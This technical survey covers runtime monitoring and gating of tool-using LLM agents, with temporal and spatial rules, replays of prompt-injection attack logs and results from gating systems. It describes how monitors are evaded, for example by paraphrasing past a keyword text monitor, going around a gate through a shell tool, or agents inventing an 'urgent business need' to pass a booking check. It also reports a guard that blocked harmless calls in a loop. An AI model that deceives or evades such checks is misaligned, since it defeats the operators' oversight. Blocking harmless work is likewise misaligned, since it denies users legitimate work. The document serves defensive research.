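| Nodes | Meaning of an edge from A to B | Example of a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | A can send B a message. | Every reviewer can reach the Orchestrator within two hops. |
| Agents, data stores and web pages | Data can pass from A to B, because an agent can read or write there. | No route leads from the password store to a public page. |
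| Data domains, such as "internal" and "partner" | A channel from A to B is open. | Customer records can't reach a domain without permission to hold them. |

Suppose the Security agent can read a password store and can message the Orchestrator. An operator later gives the Orchestrator a tool for posting on a public issue tracker. This completes a route from the store through both agents to the tracker. The following formula, evaluated at the password store, is now false:

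not (not filter reach public)

The monitor can raise an alarm as soon as the Orchestrator receives the tool, before any password has moved. The formula would still hold if all messages from the Security agent had to pass through a filter that removes passwords. As with Rule 3, the monitor needs information about the whole group, because the Security agent's permissions and the Orchestrator's each look harmless on their own.

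"Reach" concerns messages that agents could send through the channels open now, whereas the causal order is built from messages they actually sent. A deployment can therefore break the password rule without leaking anything, so the right response to an alarm is to close a channel rather than change every password.

"Reach" also examines the graph at a single moment, which can miss a leak. Suppose the Security agent loses its link to the Orchestrator on Monday, and the Orchestrator gets its posting tool on Tuesday. At no time does a complete route exist, but the Orchestrator may have received a password earlier and still have it in its context or a file. The monitor therefore has to record where the data may be and check the formula from each of those places:

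always (may hold a password → not (not filter reach public))

Here a node enters the lasting state "may hold a password" when it receives data from a node already in that state. This is cautious, since most messages from the Security agent won't contain a password.

Reachability, hop counts and changing graphs also apply to agents. Weights can too, if they have a clear meaning. Nenzi and colleagues applied STREL to a simulated epidemic in which the nodes were people. They gave each contact the weight −ln(p), where p was the probability of infection, so adding weights along a route is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. For example, contacts with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1 have weights of about 0.7 and 2.3, and their sum of 3.0 corresponds to a probability of 0.05. One could describe the spread of a malicious instruction between agents in the same way, after estimating how likely each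 agent is to pass it on.

Continuous distance loses its meaning in an agent graph, so robustness loses much of its value. A drone 40 metres from an obstacle is still at least 39 metres away after moving one metre. In an agent graph, one new permission can make a public page a direct neighbour, even if it was four hops away or unreachable before. A large margin in hops is therefore a poor indicator of how close the deployment is to breaking the rule.

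A useful distance is harder to define for text. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) notes that STL usually describes signals with values in a continuous metric space, where distance is defined. "The change is approved" and "the change is not approved" differ by one word but have opposite meanings. If a labeller gives a numerical score, a monitor could subtract a threshold from it, but the result would measure the labeller's confidence, not how much the message would have to change before it broke the rule.

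Robustness still makes sense for counts and times. If the agents started 43 machines in the last hour, the margin for Rule 3 is 7 machines. If a critical report has been open for 52 minutes, the margin for Rule 2 is 8 minutes. An operator could use either margin as an early warning. The two margins should stay separate, because STL's rule for "and" would take the smaller of 7 machines and 8 minutes, which can't be meaningfully compared.

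### One graph for physical places and data

In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, which the MESAS 2026 conference accepted, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues apply spatial rules to language-model agents. Their main example is a single simulated agent that plans military medical evacuations. It makes four tool calls:

1. It requests the protective medical marking for an aircraft.
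2. It plans a route across the front line, which is lawful for a protected flight.
3. It changes the list of goods on board. The structured field still says "cargo", but the free text mentions ammunition.
4. It orders the aircraft to cross the line.

Each call is permissible on its own, but together they misuse the medical marking. To detect this, a monitor has to combine the aircraft's location, earlier events and the content of the text. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues therefore use a spatial, a temporal and a text monitor that all read the same events.

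The spatial monitor uses one graph with two kinds of nodes. Physical nodes include landing zones, threats and terrain, and the edges between them have lengths in kilometres. Information nodes are computers, each in a domain such as "medical" or "partner". The edges between them are one-way channels with weight 0 inside a domain and 1 between domains, so the length of a route is the number of domain boundaries it crosses.

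The same "reach" operator works for rules about place and rules about connection. One rule forbids landing zones that have a route to a threat of 4 km or less that doesn't cross terrain that hides the aircraft. A zone 3 km from a threat breaks this rule, but another only 2.5 km away obeys it because the only route to the threat crosses such terrain. A second rule prohibits open routes from patient records to a forbidden domain. The agent breaks it by opening a channel that completes such a route, even if no record has moved yet.

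Two computers in the same domain are at distance 0, and the distance from computer A to computer B can differ from the distance from B to A. Shortest routes are still well defined. However, Nenzi and colleagues assume that every edge has a positive length in their algorithm for length-limited "reach", which might never stop on a loop of zero-length edges. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues instead use a shortest-path search, which can handle edges of length 0.

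### Why the temporal monitor can't do everything

Although MFOTL can refer to data, times and agents, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues argue that it can't replace a separate spatial monitor, because no single MFOTL formula expresses the rule about patient records for graphs of every size. A first-order formula can express that a channel leads from a to b, or that there is some c with channels from a to c and from c to b. Each further step needs another part of the formula, and any given formula has only finitely many parts. By a standard result, no first-order formula defines reachability on all finite graphs. MFOTL's temporal operators don't help, because they refer to other points in time and not to further steps through the graph at one moment.

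This result does not apply when the number of nodes has a fixed limit. If a deployment will never have more than 20 nodes, for example, a formula can list every route length up to 19 and look up the current channels at each event. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that temporal logics with recursion can express reachability. The recursive rules for chains of delegation mentioned earlier use this kind of logic. An ordinary program could also compute reachability and pass the answer to MonPoly as a proposition. The argument therefore shows that something outside a fixed MFOTL formula has to compute routes, but not that three separate monitors are necessary.

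### Combining the verdicts

Each of the three monitors reports one of the four verdicts, which from best to worst are "satisfied", "presumably satisfied", "presumably violated" and "violated". Only the text monitor uses the two "presumably" verdicts, because only it makes heuristic judgements. The combined verdict is the worst of the three. The system records which monitors gave that verdict so that a person can check the decision.

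Taking the worst verdict isn't enough for the ammunition example. The spatial monitor has to report that the aircraft is crossing the line, but if it treated every crossing as a violation, it would also stop lawful flights. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues therefore allow a rule to have guards, which are conditions that must all be true for the rule to apply. If any guard is false, the rule counts as satisfied. Adding a guard can never cause an additional refusal, but a guard that is wrongly false silently switches the rule off.

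### How well the combination worked

In the tests, the system checked each call before it took effect and refused calls it judged to break a rule. Only the temporal rules were also checked separately offline with an established tool, MonPoly. It found violations at the same six points in the medical traces as the study's own temporal monitor. The spatial and text monitors were reference implementations, and the text monitor only searched for a fixed list of words.

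Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues wrote nine attacks and nine harmless traces for medical evacuation. They then wrote a matching set for military supplies:

| Monitors in use | Successful attacks, out of 9 | Harmless traces with a refusal, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0 |
| Spatial only | 7 | 0 |
| Temporal only | 7 | 0 |
| Text only | 7 | 0 |
| Spatial and temporal | 5 | 0 |
| Temporal and text | 4 | 0 |
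| Spatial and text | 3 | 0 |
| Spatial and temporal, with correct text labels supplied | 3 | 0 |
| All three, refusing only definite violations | 1 | 0 |
| All three, also refusing presumed violations | 0 | 0 |
| A check of each call without any memory | 6 | 3 |

Both sets gave the same numbers, but they aren't independent evidence, because each supply attack copies the structure of a medical one. The attacks were also written to break these particular rules, so removing a monitor unsurprisingly lets some through. The row with correct labels is more informative because it shows that labelling existing records in advance isn't enough. An agent can write a new summary that contains patient data and has no label yet. Correct labels were enough in a third, civilian set about personal data.

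Nine attacks are too few to estimate a success rate, because even with no successes the 95% confidence interval reaches 29.9%. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues therefore generated 400 random scenarios for each of the two military settings, varying distances, channels, deadlines and the position of harmless calls. All three monitors together missed no attack and refused no harmless trace, with upper confidence limits of 1.8% and 2.0%. Single monitors missed 71% to 85% of the attacks, and the best pair missed 28%. The random scenarios came from seven families based on the original attacks, so they test variations of known attacks rather than new kinds. Someone who paraphrased to avoid the words on the text monitor's list would still get past it.

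The random scenarios also exposed a bug. The system looked up permission for a channel under the domain's name, but permission for a direct transfer under the partner's name. It therefore refused all 33 harmless scenarios in which the agent had permission to open a channel. The handwritten attack on this rule involved no permission, so both lookups failed and the test did not reveal the bug. The results above come from the corrected version.

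Checking an event took 5.2 microseconds on average in the medical setting, and 99% of checks took at most 13.3 microseconds. These times exclude the language model and the network. Calls that required a route search took longest, so a much larger graph would make checking slower.

### When the agent can try again

A refusal changes what an agent does next, which fixed traces can't show. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues first let a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, plan evacuations for 12 episodes under each condition. When its input contained a malicious instruction, it reached a forbidden state in 6 of 12 episodes without the monitors and in none with them. When there was no such instruction, it reached one in 1 episode without the monitors and in none with them. But the monitors refused an average of 4.6 calls per episode when there was no malicious instruction, compared with 2.4 when there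 was one. The agent could plan around these refusals, but doing so took extra work.

A larger test replaced the language model with a simple program that always chose the fastest hospital and didn't know the rules about patient records. After a refusal, it used the stated reason to try another hospital or to request a missing permission. Over 400 episodes, the results were:

| | Without monitors | With monitors |
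|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a violation | 77.0% | 0% |
| Episodes in which the record was delivered | 100% | 85.0% |

The monitors refused at least one call in 308 episodes. In 248 of these, the program still delivered the record lawfully, usually after two extra tool calls. It gave up in the other 60, which account for all the lost deliveries. No permitted hospital was reachable in those episodes, so any delivery would have broken the rules. A language model might not recover as reliably as this program, which had a fixed and suitable response to each kind of refusal. In further tests, the guarantees failed where the check didn't cover every tool that could produce a forbidden result.

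## Testing the monitor on recorded traces

Before a monitor checks live agents, its operator can run it on logs that agents have already produced. Replay needs no new model calls, and a mistake in the monitor does no damage. The operator can also try several versions of a rule on exactly the same behaviour. But replay doesn't find every fault, so it is best to combine it with three other checks:

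| Check | Faults it reveals | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Replay old logs | The rule raises too many alarms, misses known violations or never applies. | faults that only show in situations the old logs don't contain |
| Run two independent engines on the same events | One engine has a bug, or the two interpret the formula differently. | a wrong rule or wrong events, which both engines share |
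| Generate traces that differ in one deciding factor | The formula has a wrong time limit, variable or order of events. | violations that the author of the traces didn't think of |
| Check the event mapping by hand | The labeller gives calls the wrong type or pairs them with the wrong results. | events that never reached the log |

### Five rules on recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues carried out such a replay in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, which appeared at the CPSIoTSec workshop in 2026. They wrote five general rules, each of which requires an earlier approval for one type of risky action:

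- destructive actions, such as deleting or cancelling something;
- removing a protection, such as disabling an alarm or unlocking a door;
- financial actions, such as transfers and payments;
- exports, such as sending, sharing or uploading data;
- changes to a device or its configuration.

For destructive actions, the formula is:

always, for every action a: destructive(a) → (true since approved(a))

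The rules were applied to three public collections of recorded runs. AgentDojo tests whether instructions planted in emails, files or web pages can divert an agent from its task. The AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o include 1,931 successful attacks and 123 harmless runs. STAC contains 483 attacks in which a series of ordinary-looking tool calls leads to a harmful last step. R-Judge contains 301 unsafe and 270 safe records from many settings.

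| Collection | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | the collection has none |
| R-Judge | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

Detection was low on R-Judge because most of the harm there is in what the text says, such as misinformation or unsafe advice. Even a well-written rule about types of tool calls can't detect this kind of harm.

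The AgentDojo averages hide large differences between tasks. In banking, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs, because both involve moving money. In travel booking, they flagged 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of harmless runs. Detection also ranged from 48.4% to 91.7% across the 22 models that produced the runs. An operator therefore can't assume these rates will hold for another deployment and should replay that deployment's own logs.

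Replay also shows whether an alarm would have come in time. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, the first alarm came before the final harmful call, typically one call earlier. In another 17.7%, it came at the harmful call itself. A monitor that blocks actions could still have stopped these later-detected attacks, but one that only alerts a person would probably have been too late.

A rule that raises no alarm may never have applied. The rule about removing protections never fired on AgentDojo, because no tool there can remove one. *AgentLTL* reports a similar effect with its rule that every name in an answer must come from a tool result. A stricter prompt made more answers comply, but most of the additional compliant answers were refusals, which contain no names to check. Replay results should therefore include how often each rule's trigger occurred. For example, the result for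 Rule 1 should read "no violations in 400 merges", because "no violations" alone could mean that nobody merged anything.

### Why the rules only detected risky actions

The formula above allows a destructive action after an approval, but none of the AgentDojo runs contains an approval event. The condition "true since approved(a)" was therefore always false, so the rule prohibited every destructive action. A list of forbidden words would have produced the same verdicts. Explicit approvals were also rare in the other two collections, with 6 in 483 STAC chains and 2 in 571 R-Judge records. None of the three collections includes real timestamps, so Kekatos and colleagues couldn't use them to test rules with deadlines.

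Better log formats alone would not solve this. Each AgentDojo run has one user message, which sets the task, so the user cannot approve something the agent proposes later. STAC users write several messages, but only 3 of the 483 chains contain an approval before the harmful step.

As a control, Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 customer-service runs from τ-bench, whose policy requires agents to get the user's confirmation before changing anything. In 52.5% of these runs, the user gave explicit permission before the agent made a change. So approvals do appear in logs when the agents' procedure includes asking for them. But τ-bench doesn't label attacks, so it can't be used to measure detection.

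### Twelve fields for every event

Kekatos and colleagues propose that agent logs record twelve fields for each event. The uses in the table are examples:

| Fields | What a rule can use them for |
|---|---|
| timestamp | deadlines and limits per hour |
| actor, tool, action | who did what, and with which tool |
| object, recipient | connecting an approval to one version, file or payee |
| source, trust domain | where a value came from, and whether to rely on it |
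| approval identifier, session identifier | which approval and which piece of work an action belongs to |
| state before, state after | what the action changed |

The three collections record the tool and the action, and often the object or the recipient. They lack the timestamp, both identifiers, both states and the trust domain. The agent's runtime has all of this missing information when it calls a tool, so the information is easy to record then but may be impossible to record later.

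The list isn't quite enough for several agents, because it has no field for the order of events across agents. A log for the code-review deployment should also include the event numbers and message identifiers described earlier.

### Rules about a particular payee or recipient

One relevant piece of history does exist in AgentDojo, namely the accounts and addresses that appeared earlier in a run. Consider two banking runs in which the agent reads its inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the first run, the money goes to a supplier from the transaction history. In the second, it goes to an account number that appears only in a planted email. The final call looks equally ordinary in both, but the following rule tells them apart:

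always, for every payee p: transfer(p) → (true since known(p))

Here "known(p)" holds when p appears as the sender or recipient in earlier account data. Kekatos and colleagues wrote a similar rule for email, which accepts only recipients from earlier directory or calendar entries. These were the results on runs with GPT-4o:

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
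| Banking: any financial action without approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Banking: transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Workspace: any export without approval | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Workspace: email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

Both rules removed a larger share of the false alarms than of the detections. There were only 25 harmless runs in banking and 46 in the workspace, but the improvement also appeared in a much larger set that combined all the recorded models. In that set, the payee rule cleared 75 of 700 harmless runs that the general rule had flagged, and the recipient rule cleared 37 of 1,376.

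The gain was smaller when the general rules for other actions stayed in force, because many harmless runs also triggered another rule. Over all four AgentDojo settings, the share of harmless runs with an alarm fell from 29.0% to 24.2%. An operator who refines one rule should therefore measure the whole set of rules again. Before any rule relies on recorded history, the operator must authenticate any part of that history that untrusted parties could have written.

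### Checking the event mapping by hand

The labeller in this study searched tool names for keywords. One approval keyword, "ack" (short for "acknowledge"), also matched "slack", so 595 calls to tools that invite or remove Slack users counted as approvals, and each one suppressed every later alarm in its run. After Kekatos and colleagues corrected the keyword, detection on the Slack runs rose from 40.3% to 63.9%. They also found that "transaction" matched tools that only look up transactions, so reading an account's history counted as a payment. Correcting this lowered the share of harmless runs flagged from 32.5% to 29.3%.

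Some faults of this kind are harder to fix with keywords. In one STAC chain, the agent calls a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" and then deletes data. The labeller counts the first call as an approval, so the monitor raises no alert, even though every STAC chain is an attack. But the agent made that call itself, and the tool's name doesn't show that a person approved the deletion.

To measure the labeller's accuracy, Kekatos and colleagues assigned types to 54 tools by hand without looking at the monitor's results. The labeller gave 47 of them (87.0%) the right main type. Across all types, 90% of those it assigned were correct, and it found 84% of those it should have assigned. They then repeated the replay with other plausible mappings. Detection on AgentDojo ranged from 69.0% to 79.9%, and the share of harmless runs flagged ranged from 26.0% to 43.9%. Many competing monitors would differ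 by less than this, so a detection rate means little without a description of the mapping used.

A mapping also has to connect each call with its result. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) describes a set of τ-bench labels originally produced by a program that matched calls to results by identifier. Most τ-bench runs reuse identifiers, so the program paired some completed actions with unrelated results. In the code-review deployment, such a fault could attach version 7's passing result to the test run of version 8.

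*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* warns that a single call can make several facts true at once, and that they must all enter the trace as one event. Suppose a rule accepts approvals from the last six steps, and each call produces three facts. If the mapping gives every fact its own step, the window covers two calls instead of six, which can change the monitor's verdicts without causing an error.

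Finally, the log may omit what happened inside a tool. Fu, Wang and colleagues developed RAS-Eval, a system for testing the security of agents. In an example they give, an audit script secretly creates a forbidden directory, and a later cleanup step deletes it. The log shows only that the agent ran the script, and the final state of the computer looks clean. RAS-Eval therefore also records the parts of the computer's state that its temporal rules mention, throughout the run. For Rule 1, the operator can compare the log with the code repository. Every merge in the repository should have a matching event in the log, and any merge without one points to a route that the monitor doesn't cover.

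### Comparing engines

The reference monitor that Kekatos and colleagues wrote flagged the same 347 STAC chains as MonPoly, VeriMon and DejaVu. The match with DejaVu is the strongest evidence against a bug, because DejaVu uses a different algorithm from MonPoly and comes from other developers. But all four monitors read events from the same mapping, so if "ack" had matched a tool name in STAC, they would all have given the same wrong verdicts.

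Someone found the fault in the τ-bench labels by rewriting every rule from the policy text, including the step that reads the raw log. This takes more work than running a second engine on existing events, but it also tests the mapping and the interpretation of the rule. An audit of the same labels also found that some did not match the policy text. For example, they treated a booking through JFK airport as one the user hadn't named, although the user had asked for New York.

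The second program can be slow and simple. For Rule 3, a script could go back through the log at every machine start and count the starts in the preceding hour. It would be too slow for a live monitor, but a few thousand events are enough to find most disagreements, and the script shares no code with MonPoly's tables.

### Generating traces near the limit

Old logs rarely contain the cases in which a small mistake in a formula matters. A generated pair of traces can test one such case if the traces differ only in the factor that should decide the verdict. Kekatos and colleagues used a rule that a person's consent to an export is valid for 24 hours:

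| Hour | Event | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | consent | – |
| 12 | export | allowed |
| 48 | export | violated |
| 50 | new consent | – |
| 60 | export | allowed |

The three exports are identical except for the time since the last consent. Kekatos and colleagues generated 1,400 traces for seven rules, including cases just inside and just outside a limit, and MonPoly judged all of them correctly. They also altered traces in six ways and checked the effect on the verdict. For example, adding an irrelevant event should not change the verdict, but moving a consent outside the permitted period should. MonPoly passed all 780 of these tests. Because the same people wrote the rules and the traces, these results show that the monitor applies the rules correctly, but not that the rules detect real attacks.

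For Rule 2, two traces could be identical except that the acknowledgement comes after 59 minutes in one and after 61 minutes in the other. Another pair could differ only in whether the acknowledgement refers to the right report.

Traces that test group rules need more care. Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, study workflows in which every step passes its own check but the whole run breaks a rule. They set two conditions for a valid test trace: every step must comply with its own limits, and no single step may be enough to cause the violation. Otherwise a monitor that checks each step separately might also catch the violation, and we couldn't tell from the test whether a monitor can check the group rule. Suppose each agent may start up to 20 machines per hour. Three agents that each start 17 machines within an hour would violate Rule 3, with a total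 of 51. In the compliant twin of this trace, one agent starts only 16, which brings the total to the permitted 50.

Randomly generated traces can miss whole branches of a workflow. *Agentproof* (2026) checked 18 workflows against 15 temporal rules, using both random traces and an analysis of the workflow graphs. The graph analysis found a path on which nobody reviewed an email that an agent had drafted, but none of the random traces took that path. If the agents follow a fixed workflow, the operator should generate at least one trace for every branch.

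### Most alarms are false when harm is rare

A detection rate of 70.1% with alarms on 29.3% of harmless runs may sound tolerable, but it also matters how common harmful runs are. Suppose 1 run in 1,000 is harmful. Among 100,000 runs, 100 are harmful and the monitor flags about 70 of them. It also flags about 29,270 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The odds that an alarm is genuine are:

(1 / 999) × (70.1 / 29.3) ≈ 1 / 418

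Only about 1 alarm in 420 is genuine. A better rule has to raise the ratio of the detection rate to the false alarm rate. In banking, the payee rule raises this ratio from 1.80 to 2.92. With the same share of harmful runs, about 1 alarm in 340 would then be genuine instead of 1 in 560, but the rule would still be useless for blocking payments.

For half of all alarms to be genuine at the original detection rate, the monitor could flag only about 1 in 1,400 harmless runs. To be 95% confident that it meets this target, the operator would need to test it on about 4,300 harmless runs, even if it raised no alarms on them. AgentDojo has only 123 for GPT-4o. Kekatos and colleagues therefore recommend using the general rules to choose runs for a person to review, not to block actions.

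Harm is sometimes more common. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports that 8 of 60 runs of one model on the ClawsBench benchmark violated a policy. If the monitor had the same error rates there, about 27% of its alarms would be genuine. The operator should therefore estimate the share of harmful runs from the deployment's own logs, by having people read a random sample that includes runs without alarms.

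The calculation also depends on what the rule is for. An unapproved transfer is only an indirect sign of an attack, so the monitor can apply the rule perfectly and still raise thousands of false alarms. Rule 1 directly describes what the operator wants to prevent, so it raises a false alarm only if an event is mislabeled, lost or recorded out of order. Better logging can reduce all three errors.

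### Recorded traces of several agents

AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge mostly record one agent at a time, so they can't test rules that connect agents. Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues note in *TAMAS* that existing safety benchmarks generally focus on single agents. The trace collections used in *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) are similarly unbalanced, with 184 multi-agent traces in one and 8,337 traces of a web agent in another. AFTraj-2K is a larger multi-agent collection, with over 2,000 runs, but *Dream2Discern* (2026) describes its labels as task success or failure. A run can complete its task and still break Rule 1, so these labels can't replace labels for each rule.

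Three multi-agent datasets from 2026 come closer:

| Dataset | Contents | Labels | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIOLA | 114 runs with 1,709 calls in its test and development sets | compliance with the policies that apply to the agents | Only 18 runs are harmless. |
| Annotations in *Beyond Corrected Memory* | 360 runs from three existing collections, 43 of them with violations | the kind of mistake, such as an unsupported assumption | The labels don't refer to a deployment's own rules. |
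| PhantomEcosystem | 200 workflow cases | violations of nine security rules | The cases come from templates, not from real logs. |

Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, used VIOLA to test a language model they had trained to judge each call separately. The model missed 18 of the 96 violating runs and blocked 12 of the 18 harmless ones. Shang and colleagues attribute the wrongly blocked runs partly to run length, which averages about 15 calls, because one false alarm is enough to block a run. If errors were independent, a false alarm on 7% of harmless calls would block about two-thirds of harmless runs of that length.

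The annotations in *Beyond Corrected Memory* (2026) come from ordinary runs, and the annotators didn't know whether a run had completed its task. This makes the annotations useful for estimating how often such mistakes occur without an attacker. PhantomEcosystem, from *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026), has the most precise labels of the three. A program that checks the nine rules agreed with the labels in 98.5% of cases, and it lists the broken rules for each case it blocks. However, the program had complete information about which data were sensitive and which agent owned them, which a deployed monitor often lacks.

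None of these datasets can replace labelled logs from the deployment. For the code-review agents, two people could independently review past merges, critical reports and busy hours. For each rule, they would record which version, report or group of machines broke it and at which event. They also need a label for cases that can't be decided from the log, such as a test failure and a merge whose order is unknown. Otherwise they would have to guess, and a correct "inconclusive" from the monitor would be counted as an error.

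## Letting the monitor block actions

To prevent a violation instead of reporting it, a monitor has to hold a proposed action, check whether it may run, and then release or block it.

Ferrando distinguishes two kinds of events in AgenticRV. At a decision event, the system holds an operation until the monitors have responded. At an observation event, it only records what happened. AgenticRV can hold calls to local tools, MCP requests and outgoing A2A messages if they go through its wrappers. It can only record a model's output, the route a workflow takes or a status update from a remote agent. A log entry written before an action doesn't show that anything held the action, because a passive recorder can write the same entry.

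### Attempts and effects

A refused merge is still an attempt, but it has no effect on the code. Ferrando keeps attempts and completed effects apart because a gate that confuses them can block legitimate work. Suppose the rule is "no agent ever attempts to merge an untested version", and the Committer proposes version 7 too early:

| Event | Automaton that stays violated | Gate that checks the current request |
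|---|---|---|
| 1. The Committer proposes merging version 7 | violated, refuses | refuses |
| 2. Version 7 passes its tests | violated | – |
| 3. The Committer proposes version 7 again | violated, refuses | allows the merge |
| 4. The Committer proposes version 8, which has also passed | violated, refuses | allows the merge |

The automaton applies its rule correctly, since refusing the first attempt doesn't undo that attempt. But if it were used as a gate, it would refuse every later request. Ferrando calls this fail-stop behaviour, and it makes sense if the operator wants to abandon a task after one violation. Otherwise the gate should only decide whether the current request is permitted, given what has actually happened. The past-time recurrence for Rule 1 does this, and a separate audit monitor can keep the violation on record.

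The gate for Rule 3 has to count machines that started, not requests to start one. If it counted refused requests too, an agent that retried once a minute would add 60 to the hourly count, and the gate would never open again. Xiao and colleagues avoid this in ContrAgent by removing a refused call from the monitored trace.

### When blocking guarantees a rule

Ferrando proves that a gate prevents every violation of a safety rule under four conditions:

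1. Every effect passes through the gate.
2. Decisions and effects happen one at a time, so the gate always checks a request against the effects that have really been completed.
3. The gate rejects every action that would break the rule, and no action can run before the gate has answered.
4. If the gate refuses or fails, the action does not run.

The proof is by induction on the completed effects. Let L be the set of effect sequences that obey the rule. It contains the empty sequence ε, and because this is a safety rule, every prefix of a sequence in L is also in L. Let u be the sequence of effects completed so far and x the effect of the pending action.

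- At the start, u = ε, which is in L.
- If the gate refuses x, then u stays the same and is still in L.
- If the gate releases x, conditions 3 and 4 rule out that ux breaks the rule, so ux is in L.

Every sequence of completed effects therefore obeys the rule.

Each condition can fail in practice. A Committer with a general shell tool can merge without passing the gate, which breaks condition 1. A labeller that misses a test failure breaks condition 3.

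Blocking actions cannot enforce every safety property. Rule 2 is a safety property because it has a deadline, but it is violated when an hour passes without an acknowledgement, so there is no action for the gate to block. The gate can only remind the Orchestrator or block other actions until it responds.

Ferrando tested the gate on a scripted incident-response workflow with two monitors. One was a temporal monitor that required a recent approval and a recent checkpoint before any repair, and the other was a short program that checked the destination and text of reports. Of 34 requests, 6 were unsafe. Together the monitors stopped all 6 and allowed the other 28, including safe requests that came after a refusal. Each monitor on its own let 2 unsafe requests through.

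### What to do after a refusal

The simplest gate only refuses actions. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) found that this often leaves agents stuck. In one of its tasks, the user asks for a business-class flight that company rules forbid, and the agent should book economy instead. AgentSpec, whose rules combine triggers, conditions and responses, blocked the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs but didn't suggest an alternative. In five runs the agent booked no flight.

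An explanation isn't always enough. DynaGuard, a language model that judges calls against an English policy, refused 50 calls in a row by a Gemma 4 agent, including harmless lookups, because it wrongly treated each one as needing the user's confirmation. Its input contained only calls that had run, so it couldn't take earlier refusals into account. A gate should therefore record refused calls, if only to detect such loops.

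MENTOR returns the rule the call would have broken and suggests an allowed call, such as the same booking in economy class. To find one, it models the task as a game between the agent and its environment. For each situation, it computes which calls would make a violation unavoidable and which would bring the task closer to completion. It also prevents the agent from finishing while a required step is missing, up to a fixed number of calls.

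A gate that explains its rule can show an agent what to claim to get past it. When there was no gate, the booking tool rejected business class with a message that an urgent business need was required, and agents often invented one. MENTOR accepts an urgent need only if it appears in the user's request.

Another option is to prevent the model from writing a forbidden call. A language model writes a call one token (a short piece of text) at a time, and each possible next token has a probability. MENTOR's "token shield" sets a token's probability to zero if it can only lead to forbidden tool names. If "book_flight" is forbidden and "book_train" is allowed, the shared beginning "book_" stays available. The shield also raises the probability of calls that make progress. But it restricts each argument separately, so a call can still contain a forbidden combination of permitted values. MENTOR therefore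 checks the finished call again.

Masking requires access to the model's token probabilities, which commercial providers usually don't give in full. Concordat instead offers the model only the permitted tools, which is coarser but works with any model.

ContrAgent can also pass a refused call to a person. This suits rare, high-stakes actions, but the situation can change while the person is deciding. For example, a test may fail during the 20 minutes someone takes to approve a merge. The gate therefore has to check the rule again just before releasing the action.

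### Four systems and what they were tested on

| System | Rule language | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | "before", "after" and similar operators, with conditions on arguments, results and stored data | three Qwen3 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 | 165 customer-service tasks from τ-bench and 34 adversarial ones |
| AgentLTL | first-order LTL on finite traces | seven models from the Gemma, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi families | artificial procedures with arithmetic tools, 360 runs per model and setting |
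| MENTOR | LTL on finite traces, plus constraints on arguments | four open-weight models, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 191 tasks from the MANTRA benchmark, and others |
| ContrAgent | LTL on finite traces, split into an assumption about the environment and a guarantee by the agent | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite | 280 tasks from SOPBench, which tests whether agents follow written procedures |

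Each of these live tests ran the same models on the same tasks with and without the gate, so the results within each test are directly comparable. The four studies define success differently, though, so their figures can't be ranked against one another.

**Agent-C.** Before each call, this system asks an SMT solver whether any continuation of the trace could still satisfy the rules. If not, it discards the call. With open-weight models it then backtracks to an earlier point in the generated text, and with closed models it has to prompt again. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* reports these results on ordinary tasks:

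| Model and setting | Tasks with a violation, no gate | Task success, no gate | Task success, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 7.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 30.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 8.1% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 28.7% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 62.3% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 64.7% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

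Agents running with Agent-C committed no violations, as its design guarantees for rules written in its own language. The success rate is more informative, but a run counts as successful only if it also broke no rule, so part of the gain comes from removing violations. In the adversarial retail tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did what the malicious user wanted in 29% of cases without a gate and in none with Agent-C. The ICLR 2026 version of the paper reports lower success rates overall but a similar gain for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 66.1% to 69.3%.

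The tests with Qwen models also compared Agent-C with other gates. On the airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec succeeded slightly more often than Agent-C (38.7% against 35.8%), but 20.7% of its runs contained a violation. Tasks with this model took an average of 333 seconds without a gate, 409 with AgentSpec, 480 with Agent-C and 494 with DynaGuard.

Backtracking worked better than prompting again. With Qwen3-8B on the retail tasks, it raised success from 36.5% to 42.1%, and the model discarded an average of 18 tokens per call instead of 257.

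*AgentLTL* compares two ways of stopping a call. "Block-and-warn" refuses a call with a warning but lets it through if the agent repeats it unchanged, so it can't guarantee that any rule is followed. "Soft-block" ends the run after three violations of the same rule. Averaged over the seven models, the weighted share of rules that a run satisfied was 0.76 without enforcement, 0.85 with block-and-warn and 0.75 with soft-block.

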